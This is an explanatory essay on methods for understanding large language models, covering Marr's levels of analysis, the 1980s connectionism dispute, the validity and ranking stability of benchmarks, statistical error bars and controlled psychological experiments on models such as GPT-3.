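# How to understand large language models: experiments, interpretability and theory in cognitive science and machine learning

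## What there is to explain, and who disagrees about it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Most then go through further training to follow instructions or solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The first to become widely known was GPT-3, in 2020. By 2025, language models were performing at gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

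Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Some credit the models with abilities close to human reasoning and understanding, while others attribute the results to memorised text and shallow pattern matching. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, attribute part of the disagreement to words such as "reasoning", which researchers use in different senses. They also point out that the field has no agreed way to settle it. This second problem concerns what evidence would show what a model has learned.

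### From text to weights

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its number in the list. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each number into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, in which a step called attention mixes information from the surrounding text into each token's vector. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the model produces a probability for every token in the list.

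The arithmetic depends on weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit in the network affects another. A large model has billions of them, and training consists of adjusting them. The model processes a stretch of real text and computes, at each position,

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. A loss function then scores the prediction, usually as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the text so far is "To be or not to". A model that gave "be" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. An optimisation procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. At no point does anyone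 write a rule of grammar or a fact about the world into the network.

This first stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Companies therefore train it further on examples of requests with good responses, and then on human judgements of which answers are better. They train reasoning models once more, usually with reinforcement learning (training by reward), to write out intermediate steps before answering. After these stages, the system has been trained to do more than predict text.

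The company that trains a model has a file with every weight in it, and can record every intermediate value while the model runs. But training sets the weights jointly, and no one can tell what a single weight means by looking at it. Pinker and Prince observed in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that it is hard to find a rule or an algorithm among the units and connections of much smaller networks. They added that this proves little by itself, since the same is true of the circuit diagram of a digital computer that is proving theorems. The diagram is complete, but it is the wrong kind of description for someone who wants to know what the computer is doing.

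### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, gave the best-known account of the other kinds of description. Marr (1982) began with a supermarket cash register, which adds up prices. To explain why it adds and does not, say, multiply, he listed conditions that shoppers take for granted. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it for a refund should bring the spending back to zero. Addition satisfies these conditions, and Marr holds that they define it. This explanation belongs to the computational level, which describes what problem a system solves and why that is the right problem.

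The algorithmic level describes the procedure and how the numbers it uses are represented. A register can represent thirty-seven as 37, XXXVII or 100101. With Arabic numerals it can add the rightmost digits first and carry, which would make no sense with Roman numerals. The implementation level, below this one, describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the transistors in the register.

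Marr stressed that the three levels constrain one another only loosely, so a finding at one level can leave questions at the others unanswered. For example, he and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, but experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it. They replaced the algorithm and kept the computational theory. The experiments could test the algorithm because, as Marr put it, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Much of the behavioural work on language models relies on this difference in how algorithms fail.

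We can know how a language model is built and trained without being able to answer all three of Marr's questions about it. Keller and Eisenmann note that engineers understand the chips, the transformer is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and the developers wrote the training objective themselves, yet nobody managed to predict some of the models' abilities from these facts. The matrix multiplications are the same for every transformer of a given design, whether its weights make it good at chess or at French, so they cannot be the procedure that a particular model has learned. The objective is also an incomplete account of what a model does. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "training rewarded next-token prediction" to "prediction is all the model does" the "redescription fallacy". This inference leaves out the later training and treats the pressure that shaped a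 system as a full description of the result.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, a paper whose senior author is the Princeton psychologist Thomas Griffiths, apply the levels with these gaps in mind. At the computational level they start from the training objective because it is the part that people understand best, and use it to derive predictions about behaviour. McCoy and colleagues did this in "Embers of Autoregression", where they predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. Another method at this level is to compare a model with an ideal. For any two events A and B, coherent probability judgements satisfy

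P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

When researchers asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, for the four probabilities, its answers deviated systematically from zero, in a pattern similar to that of human judgements.

At the algorithmic level the evidence is mostly indirect, as it is in psychology. When researchers asked GPT-3 to rate how similar pairs of musical tones are, its ratings fell as the tones moved apart and rose again at the octave. The best spatial map of the tones is therefore a helix, as it is for human ratings. A model trained almost entirely on text had learned a structure that people know from hearing. The ratings don't show where in the network that structure is or whether the model uses it for anything else. To study those questions, researchers work at the level of implementation, where they replace the activity at one point in the network and see how the output changes.

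Not everyone accepts the scheme. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. They also cite James McClelland and others who doubt that every feature of behaviour can be explained by its function. These critics think a tidy account at the top level may not describe anything the network does.

### Six kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence recur in the literature, and each suits a different question.

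| Kind of evidence | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | How many of a fixed set of tasks does a model get right, and how do other models compare? |
| Controlled behavioural experiments | Which features of a task does the model's success or failure depend on? |
| Reasoning from the training task | Which problems should a system with this training find easy or hard? |
| Training experiments | What does a network learn if researchers choose what it learns from? |
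| Interpretability | Which features and computations inside the network produce a given behaviour? |
| Mathematical theory | What can networks of a given type learn, and how does the learning proceed? |

Learning mechanics, a name that Simon and colleagues proposed in 2026 for a physics-like theory of training, belongs in the last row.

Millière and Buckner discuss a case in which researchers used three of these methods to study whether language models had learned the rule that English verbs agree with their subjects or some shortcut. One group gave models the opening "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the probabilities of "are" and "is". A model that goes by the nearest noun should prefer "is", because "cabinet" is singular. Modern models prefer the correct verb in tests like this. Similar sentences in their training data might explain this, so a second group trained models only on text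 in which subject and verb are next to each other, and found that these models also got agreement right across long gaps. A third group erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and agreement got worse. Only the third experiment tested whether a model uses that internal information to choose verbs, but its result would have been hard to interpret without the other two.

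Three terms from psychology recur in these arguments. The first is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the general ability that people say it measures. For example, if a school tests arithmetic with long word problems, it may end up ranking pupils by how well they read.

A control condition is a version of a test for which a rival explanation predicts a different result. Suppose a dog sits whenever its owner says "sit" and raises a hand. To learn whether the dog knows the word, the owner has to say it with both hands still. Including the word "cabinet" provides the same kind of control in the agreement test.

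Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. Performance can understate competence, as when a good cook burns dinner while on the telephone, or overstate it, as when a tourist who doesn't speak Hungarian reads a perfect sentence of it off a card.

*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) applies the terms in a simple scheme. An experimenter predicts that a system with ability X will show behaviour Y, and that a system without it will show Z. If Y appears, it is evidence for X only to the extent that the controls have ruled out other ways of producing Y. If Y doesn't appear, the system may lack X, or something else about the test may have interfered. For example, people who can add still make mistakes in easy sums. The paper regards inferring a missing ability from a missing behaviour as the subtler of the two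 inferences.

### The dispute of the 1980s

Psychologists and philosophers had much the same dispute forty years ago. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), trained a small network to turn verbs into their past tense. Children first say "came" correctly, then "comed" or "camed", and later "came" again, and many linguists took the middle stage as proof that the child had acquired a rule. The network went through similar stages, but it contained only connections between features of a verb's sound and features of its past form, and it learned through small changes to their strengths. Rumelhart and McClelland compared the result to a honeycomb, whose pattern follows a rule that is not written anywhere in the wax. Pinker and Prince replied that the network could not represent some words, could learn rules that no human language has, and failed to master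 the English past tense. They added that on two further points its account of the children's data was indistinguishable from that of a theory with rules, so those data could not be used to choose between the theories.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) criticised networks in general. Anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs. A mind that builds its thoughts out of symbols has this symmetry automatically, because the same parts go together in either order, but a network isn't guaranteed to have it. They argued that a network with the symmetry might merely be the hardware on which a symbol system runs. This makes their argument hard to test by behaviour alone, since a network's success fits both views. They also complained that research on networks was "almost entirely experimental", with people building mechanisms and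 trying them out but having very little idea what such networks were good for in general.

Whether the mind uses symbols is still an open question. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks combine ideas and produce novelty well enough to undermine the old case that it does. They cite evidence that about 67 per cent of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text shared. Errors could inflate this figure, but they report that models generally follow the rules of syntax when they produce new text. They would settle the dispute with Marr's levels, using symbols to describe the problem that minds and models solve, and networks to come closer to describing the procedure. They grant that a gap remains, since a misspelling or a change of capital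 letters can still alter what a model does. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) defend the opposite conclusion.

### Closed models, and camps that overlap

Rumelhart and McClelland could inspect and publish everything about their network. Many of today's leading models belong to companies that release neither the weights nor the training data, so outsiders can often study only the models' behaviour, as Ku and colleagues observe. Psychologists have long studied people under the same restriction. Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist* reports a 2024 talk in which Griffiths recommended psychologists' methods for this situation. Hagendorff and colleagues add that users encounter a model's behaviour, and that behavioural methods still work on models too large for anyone to trace in detail. These reasons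 would hold even if companies released the weights and training data.

Closed models also make behavioural work harder. Outsiders who cannot search the training data cannot be sure that a test was new to the model. Later training also teaches models to answer sensitive questions with care, so direct questions may reveal little. Ku and colleagues describe a way round this, borrowed from a psychological test of implicit attitudes. GPT-4 replied cautiously when asked whether women are poor managers, but when it had to assign words to "Julia" or "Ben", it often assigned "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "management" and "salary" to Ben. Ku and colleagues report that these associations also show up in the model's later decisions, though the word choices alone could simply reflect which words occur together in text.

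These disputes do not divide psychologists from computer scientists. Melanie Mitchell, who argues that AI research needs the methods of experimental psychology, is a computer scientist. Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive scientist, was at the AI company Google DeepMind when he co-wrote *Machine Psychology*, as were three of his seven co-authors. Griffiths holds posts in psychology and computer science at Princeton, and the colleagues who joined him in the argument about symbols come from departments of psychology, linguistics and computer science.

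## Benchmark scores, controls and statistics: how the two fields judge a claim

Machine-learning researchers usually support a claim about a model with its benchmark score, while experimental psychologists usually support a claim about a mind with an experiment whose controls rule out other explanations. Both kinds of argument now appear in papers about language models, and a result that convinces researchers in one field can leave those in the other unconvinced.

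### Shared data, shared code and a public ranking

In a benchmark, researchers divide a collection of examples in two, train a model on one part, and score it on the other, called held-out data or the test set. A model that only memorised its training examples will do badly on examples it has never seen, so the score estimates how well the model would do on other similar examples.

The linguist Mark Liberman traces the competitive version of this procedure to machine translation. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Laboratories reviewed American research in the field, judged it prone to "glamor and deceit", and brought it almost to a stop for decades. It revived after a team at IBM under Fred Jelinek made progress with Canadian government records, which exist in both English and French. In the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, turned the subject into a contest in which teams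 worked on the same task. A referee scored their systems on data the teams could not see, so a sponsor who feared deceit no longer had to judge anyone's theory of language. Liberman found that error rates in such contests fall by a steady percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements.

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) thinks three practices that matured together explain the speed of modern AI research better than any particular kind of network does. Researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on public challenges with a fixed measure of success and a public ranking. When all of this is readily available, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing and see whether the score goes up. Donoho points out that such contests had already brought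 face, fingerprint and speech recognition from poor to human-level performance with older techniques. He adds that a different design could have produced the leap in image recognition that made neural networks famous in 2012. He may be right, but the effect of the contests is hard to separate from that of computing power, which by his own account grew enormously over the same years.

In 2001 another statistician, Leo Breiman, described the attitude behind the contests. Most statisticians, he wrote, build a model of how nature produced their data and draw conclusions from the model's structure. A minority treat nature as a black box and judge an algorithm only by how accurately it predicts. David Cox objected that predictive success is not the primary basis for choosing a model. His objection applies to anyone who uses a leaderboard to find out what a language model has learned, because they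 are using the minority's method to answer the kind of question the majority asks.

### Rankings that held while scores fell

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gives the best defence of benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, though he accepts most of the complaints about them. He notes that statisticians advised keeping the test set locked away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet. Thousands of teams then adjusted their models against the same test items for years. In theory, this should have made the scores misleading, because a team that keeps whatever change raises its score will end up fitting the quirks of those items.

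Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether it had. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10 is a smaller one of tiny pictures in ten classes. The team went back to the original sources, followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling pictures, and built new test sets. They then ran a decade's worth of published models on both. If L is a model's error rate, S the old test set, S′ the new one, and D and D′ the populations of pictures behind them, the change in error splits into three parts:

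L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The first bracket measures how much researchers had fitted their models to the old test items, and the second measures whether the new pictures are harder. The third is sampling error, which could account for about one percentage point with 10,000 new ImageNet pictures.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. But the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, ranked 64th on both the old and the new pictures. The latest models tended to lose less accuracy than the early ones, although they should have lost the most if years of fitting to the old pictures had caused the drop. Recht and his colleagues also recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new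 pictures. They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that the progress was real.

Hardt argues from results of this kind that benchmarks contribute rankings to science, rather than scores. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web pictures chosen to be unlike ImageNet, trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and got the same order. A ranking is enough for much of machine learning, because the field follows what *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes as an "iron rule", by which a new algorithm is accepted mainly for beating the best previous result. But a claim that a model reads as well as a person depends on the score itself, and scores moved by ten points when someone carefully repeated the same procedure.

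### What changed with language models

The ImageNet models all learned from the same pictures, but language models learn from huge collections of text that differ from company to company and that outsiders cannot inspect. One model may have seen thousands of questions like those in the test, and another hardly any. Hardt compares this to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed harder. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) raises this as an objection to his view, citing evidence that rankings hold steady only when all the models have trained on the same data.

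Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested a remedy in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They ranked 61 open models, none larger than about 14 billion weights, on 24 benchmarks. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.51, so two rankings typically disagreed about one pair in four. Even benchmarks on the same subject often produced different rankings. They then gave every model the same extra training on examples from a benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. Average τ rose to 0.74, or disagreement about one pair in eight, and among mathematics benchmarks it rose from 0.56 to 0.82.

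So unequal preparation does seem to distort the rankings. The remedy is harder to apply to the leading commercial models, since it requires further training and suitable training examples for every benchmark. It also measures how good a model becomes after brief extra training, whereas most users get the model as the company released it.

Combining many benchmarks into one ranking creates another problem. Hardt compares each benchmark to a voter, and voting systems have known paradoxes. Adding a few weak models to a popular combined ranking can change which strong model comes first, even though the strong models themselves haven't changed.

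Rankings of language models can still be fairly steady within a single benchmark. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models recognise how urgently a patient needs care, using cases from several sources. When its developers removed one source at a time, some scores changed by as much as 13.5 points. The same models stayed first and last, though models in the middle moved by up to five places.

### What a score measures

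Machine learning researchers have also criticized their own field. Ali Rahimi compared it to alchemy in 2017, when he accepted an award at a leading conference for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. Alchemists had produced useful things without understanding why their methods worked. Rahimi wanted simple experiments and theorems that would explain machine learning's methods. Yann LeCun replied that engineering has often preceded theory. A year later, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made the complaint more specific in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They described papers that presented speculation as explanation, and papers that credited a new design with gains that came from more careful tuning of the settings. To find out whether the design or the tuning raised a score, a researcher has to tune the old design equally well or remove the new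 parts one at a time, which is a control condition in the psychologist's sense.

Most language-model benchmarks were created after those criticisms. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers build them. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for benchmarks of language models. A language model and then people screened the results, leaving 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine specialists reviewed these papers, answering the same list of questions about each.

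About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". About 53 per cent gave some evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Bean and colleagues use the AIME, an American mathematics contest, to show how a sensible-looking choice can mislead. The contest forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the same problems with awkward numbers.

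The review depends on its reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The 16 per cent figure is probably one of the more reliable ones, because it is easier to tell whether a paper has error bars than whether its definition is contested.

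Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity using a method Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised for psychological tests in 1959. Two measures of the same trait should agree even if they use different methods, and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits. The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks that gave unusable rankings, and compared the rest. Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" agreed about as closely with those labelled "knowledge" as with one another.

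They then looked at single answers, using a standard model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the ability of the model taking the test and b the difficulty of the item. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, each language model should need two values of θ, one for each kind of test. The researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them both ways. Their measure of accuracy runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. Separate values for a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark improved it by just 0.011, less than the 0.016 they gained from separate values for two reasoning benchmarks. The method can find a difference where one exists. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, paired with tests of whether they refuse harmless ones, gave a gain of 0.062.

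Benchmarks agreed with each other more when they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or marking by another language model, than when they tested the same concept. The effect of format was about twice as large. In BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ's accuracy score resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other tests of bias.

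Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, so strong models may simply be strong at everything. A high rank on a reasoning benchmark is therefore weak evidence about reasoning in particular. The overlap does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model, because people's scores on different mental tests also correlate, and psychologists still distinguish vocabulary from arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern: after equal preparation, a single dimension accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in scores. They welcomed this because one ranking can then guide many choices between models, but that ranking does not show whether a model worked an answer out or remembered it.

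### Two disputed scores from 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. A language model plays through a harness, software that shows it the state of the puzzle, manages its record of earlier moves and passes on its actions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which favours no company's models, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the record.

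Both scores are valid. The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score to compare models, because other companies' models are tested under the same conditions. The 99.9 per cent score is better evidence of what Astra can do with suitable support, and it suggests that many of its failures under the standard harness came more from poor record-keeping than from an inability to work out the rules. A report that gives Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score without naming the harness omits a condition that changed the result by about 37 points.

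SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can solve programming problems from real software projects, and it checks their solutions automatically. In 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of its public tasks are broken. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score about 70 per cent. If some accepted wrong solutions, a poor programmer's score would be too high. OpenAI has an interest in the estimate because its own models compete on such tests, but outsiders can examine the public tasks. Adding more tasks of the same quality would reduce the random error in the score but not the bias caused by broken tasks.

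### A horse, and a circle on a hill

Psychologists tell students about Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and name composers by tapping a hoof. Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Many observers suspected the trainer of cheating, but the horse could perform when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 declared its abilities genuine. By 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had found that Hans was watching the questioner's face for tiny changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst could not suppress these changes in his own face even when he tried.

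Hans would have scored excellently on a benchmark of arithmetic questions, even a longer or harder one, as long as the person asking knew the answers. He was exposed when the questioner did not know them, a change that should greatly affect a horse that reads faces but not one that can add.

Mitchell's other example, which unfolded over a much longer period, began in 2007, when psychologists showed infants a wooden circle with eyes that tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. When the infants could then reach for either shape, they nearly always chose the helper. The researchers used controls that seemed to rule out other explanations, such as a liking for upward movement, and concluded that infants who cannot yet speak prefer those who help others.

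In 2012 a group led by Damian Scarf noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill, which it reached only in the helping scene. When they made the circle bounce only in the hindering scene, infants preferred the hinderer, and when it bounced in both scenes, infants chose each character about half the time. Kiley Hamlin, the first author of the original study, responded in 2015 with experiments suggesting that Scarf's version had made it harder to see that the circle was trying to climb. In 2024 a collaboration of 37 laboratories published a replication with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

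Mitchell tells the story to recommend this kind of argument to AI researchers, who she thinks seldom repeat one another's experiments with a rival explanation in mind. But the history reflects less well on psychology than her use of it suggests. The 2007 study had controls, yet five years passed before anyone challenged in print a visible difference between its two scenes. It took seventeen years for anyone to run the study on a scale that could give a firm answer, and the answer went against the original finding. Other psychology studies have had similar trouble. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported on repeats of 100 published studies, and only 36 per cent of the repeats produced a statistically significant result. Controls can only rule out explanations that someone has thought of, and they don't make up for a sample that is too small.

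Researchers can also borrow psychology's tests without its methods. *Position: Stop Using Culturally Biased Human Cognitive Benchmarks to Evaluate LLMs* (2026) objects to comparing models with human results that come mostly from Western populations, as if everyone organised concepts the same way. It adds that such tests assume a stable mind behind the answers, while a language model's answers can change when the wording changes slightly. A test that works well on people needs new controls when it is given to a language model, because the model may get the answers right in other ways.

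### Error bars

Many benchmark papers report each model's accuracy as a single figure. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. The score on the whole pool will usually lie within about two standard errors of the observed one, so anything from 72 to 88 per cent is plausible.

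Now suppose a second model answers 84 of the questions correctly. If the two models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference between them would be 5.4 points, and a lead of 4 points would mean little. Because they took the same test, we can compare them more precisely. Suppose only the second model was right on 10 questions, only the first was right on 6, and both were right or both were wrong on the other 84. Only the 16 questions on which they differ help determine which model is better. The standard error of the difference falls to 4.0 points, which is still about as large as the lead.

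These sums assume that the questions are unrelated. Suppose instead that the 100 questions come as 20 passages of text with 5 questions each. A model that misreads a passage will tend to miss several of its questions together. If m is the number of questions per passage and ρ is the correlation between two answers about the same passage, then the square of the standard error grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

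If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 3, so the standard error rises from 4 points to 6.9 and the plausible range widens to 66 to 94 per cent. The test then carries about as much information as 33 unrelated questions. If the answers about each passage were always all right or all wrong, it would carry only as much information as 20 unrelated questions, and the standard error would be about 9 points.

Larger tests help, but halving the standard error takes four times as many items. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a benchmark of 899 questions, reports from a preliminary analysis that it cannot separate models less than about 2 points apart. Its top model nevertheless stayed first in 94 per cent of random samples of half the questions, so first place was fairly secure even though the order of the closely scored models in the middle was uncertain.

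A standard error also doesn't measure the bias from a badly chosen sample. Bean and colleagues found that 17 per cent of benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their items, while 12 per cent took all their items from data that was easy to get. For the latter, the formula gives the uncertainty about a pool of questions chosen because they were available, not because researchers wanted to study them.

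Experiments on language models often have several kinds of grouping at once. A researcher may put the same 50 problems to a model in four wordings, with and without an explanation attached, which makes 400 answers but only 50 problems. Psychologists face the same difficulty when each of 30 people solves the same 20 problems, and they use mixed models to handle it. A simple one for this experiment would be

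log(P/(1 − P)) = baseline + effect of the explanation + effect of the problem + effect of the wording,

where P is the probability of a correct answer. The effect of the explanation is the quantity of interest. The model treats the problems and wordings as samples from larger sets, and estimates how much each set varies. As written, the formula assumes that the explanation helps equally under every wording. A fuller version adds a term that lets its effect differ from one wording to another. Then, if one lucky wording produced most of the benefit, the uncertainty about the explanation's average effect grows accordingly. Averaging the 400 answers would hide this. Andrew Lampinen, in *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, recounts using mixed models to study how explanations in a prompt affect a model's answers, and hopes that AI researchers will adopt them more widely.

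Models come in groups too. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models from 31 families. Models in the same family tend to succeed and fail together, so the researchers calculated error bars by resampling whole families instead of single models.

Statistics of this kind can also improve the ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) ranked models on agent benchmarks in two ways, by average score and by a statistical estimate of underlying ability. On every benchmark it examined, the ranking by estimated ability agreed better with the models' results elsewhere. However, those outside results were also benchmark scores, and the analysis treated them as exact.

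### Speed, replication and reward

Replication can mean running the same code on the same data again, or collecting new data to see whether the finding holds. Machine learning is well suited to the first kind. In Donoho's ideal case, rerunning the code takes minutes, whereas a laboratory repeating an infant study has to recruit more infants. Practice has often fallen short of this ideal. When the International Conference on Learning Representations first invited people to reproduce its papers, only 32.7 per cent of reported attempts on 95 papers reproduced most of the work, according to *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021). Some attempts failed because code or data were missing, and others because the papers' descriptions were incomplete.

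Researchers lose some of the old advantages when they study commercial language models. Outsiders cannot rerun the training, and they may lose access to a model when the company replaces it. A result can also depend on an evaluation harness that a short report does not describe.

Collecting new data takes more effort and brings less reward. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set from its sources, but few benchmarks have had such attention. Mitchell says that reviewers at AI conferences, where most of the work appears, tend to dismiss repeats and extensions of earlier studies as "incremental". She also says that researchers who report that a model lacks an ability it seemed to have are told that AI is improving too fast for their result to matter. She has a stake in this, having written such papers herself, but the conferences do face a real problem, because a careful study of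 one model may appear after its successor has passed the test. The study is then only of historical interest unless it shows which feature of the task caused the failure. If it does, other researchers can change that feature again and see whether the new model has the same weakness.

Donoho is more comfortable with the pace. He describes papers in the field as highly standardised press releases for shared data and code, and says the sharing drives progress. Sharing works well for finding methods that raise a score, but a public ranking gives nobody a reason to look for a rival explanation of the score if that explanation wouldn't lead to a better method.

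Researchers may trust benchmarks less than their publications suggest. In mid-2022, before ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed specialists in natural language processing for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Respondents split almost evenly on whether language models could understand language. They also guessed how their colleagues would answer, and greatly overestimated how many believed benchmarks were useful. Models have changed so much since then that the survey is now a record of past opinion. But such a mistake could help keep researchers reporting benchmark scores, since an author who expects reviewers to want a leaderboard result will supply one even if neither the author nor the reviewers value it much.

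## Controlled behavioural experiments on trained models

To test whether a benchmark score reflects the intended ability, an experimenter can first list other ways the model might have achieved it. In a test of analogy, the model might have remembered the answers, followed a cue in the wording, or applied a cruder rule that gives the same answers on those items. The experimenter then writes control items on which these methods give wrong answers.

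### GPT-3 as a participant

An early study of this kind gave GPT-3 twelve well-known psychological puzzles. In one, devised by Peter Wason, the solver sees four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7 and must choose which to turn over to test the claim that if a card has a vowel on one face, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 could refute the claim. GPT-3 chose these two cards, whereas most people pick A and 4.

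Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, report that the model solved six of twelve puzzles and made a typically human mistake on the other six, so it could have passed for a human participant. But the puzzles are famous, and GPT-3 had probably read many of them along with their solutions, so Binz and Schulz made small changes. When they listed the cards in a card-selection puzzle as 4, 7, A and K, the model wrongly chose A and K. In a puzzle about a taxi accident in a city where 15 per cent of the cabs are blue and 85 per cent are green, they asked how likely it was that the cab was black, and GPT-3 answered 20 per cent.

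These changes weaken the case that GPT-3 reasoned its way to A and 7, since the logic of the puzzle doesn't depend on the order of the cards. They can't show how often a model fails, because they were few and picked by hand.

Binz and Schulz then tested GPT-3 on tasks that a program generates afresh. In one, the player chooses repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. The first four choices are forced, and may show one option three times and the other only once. The player then has either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar option makes sense with six choices left, because the player can use what it learns in later choices, but not with only one left. People explore in this deliberate way. GPT-3 showed no sign of it, although it earned more than people did, so comparing scores alone would not have revealed the difference in strategy.

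Hagendorff and colleagues reviewed this kind of research, known as "machine psychology", in 2024 and criticised much of it. Many studies had copied test items word for word from psychology papers, and others used a few prompts chosen for convenience. The reviewers recommend keeping the structure of a test but changing its wording, characters and order, and running many variants. They also report that the human-like biases common in earlier models had largely disappeared from the models of that time. Researchers could not tell from the old test items whether the newer models reasoned better or had already seen the puzzles.

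### Analogies in an altered alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Problems like this became the centre of a dispute that began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023). The paper compared GPT-3 with people, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on four kinds of analogy.

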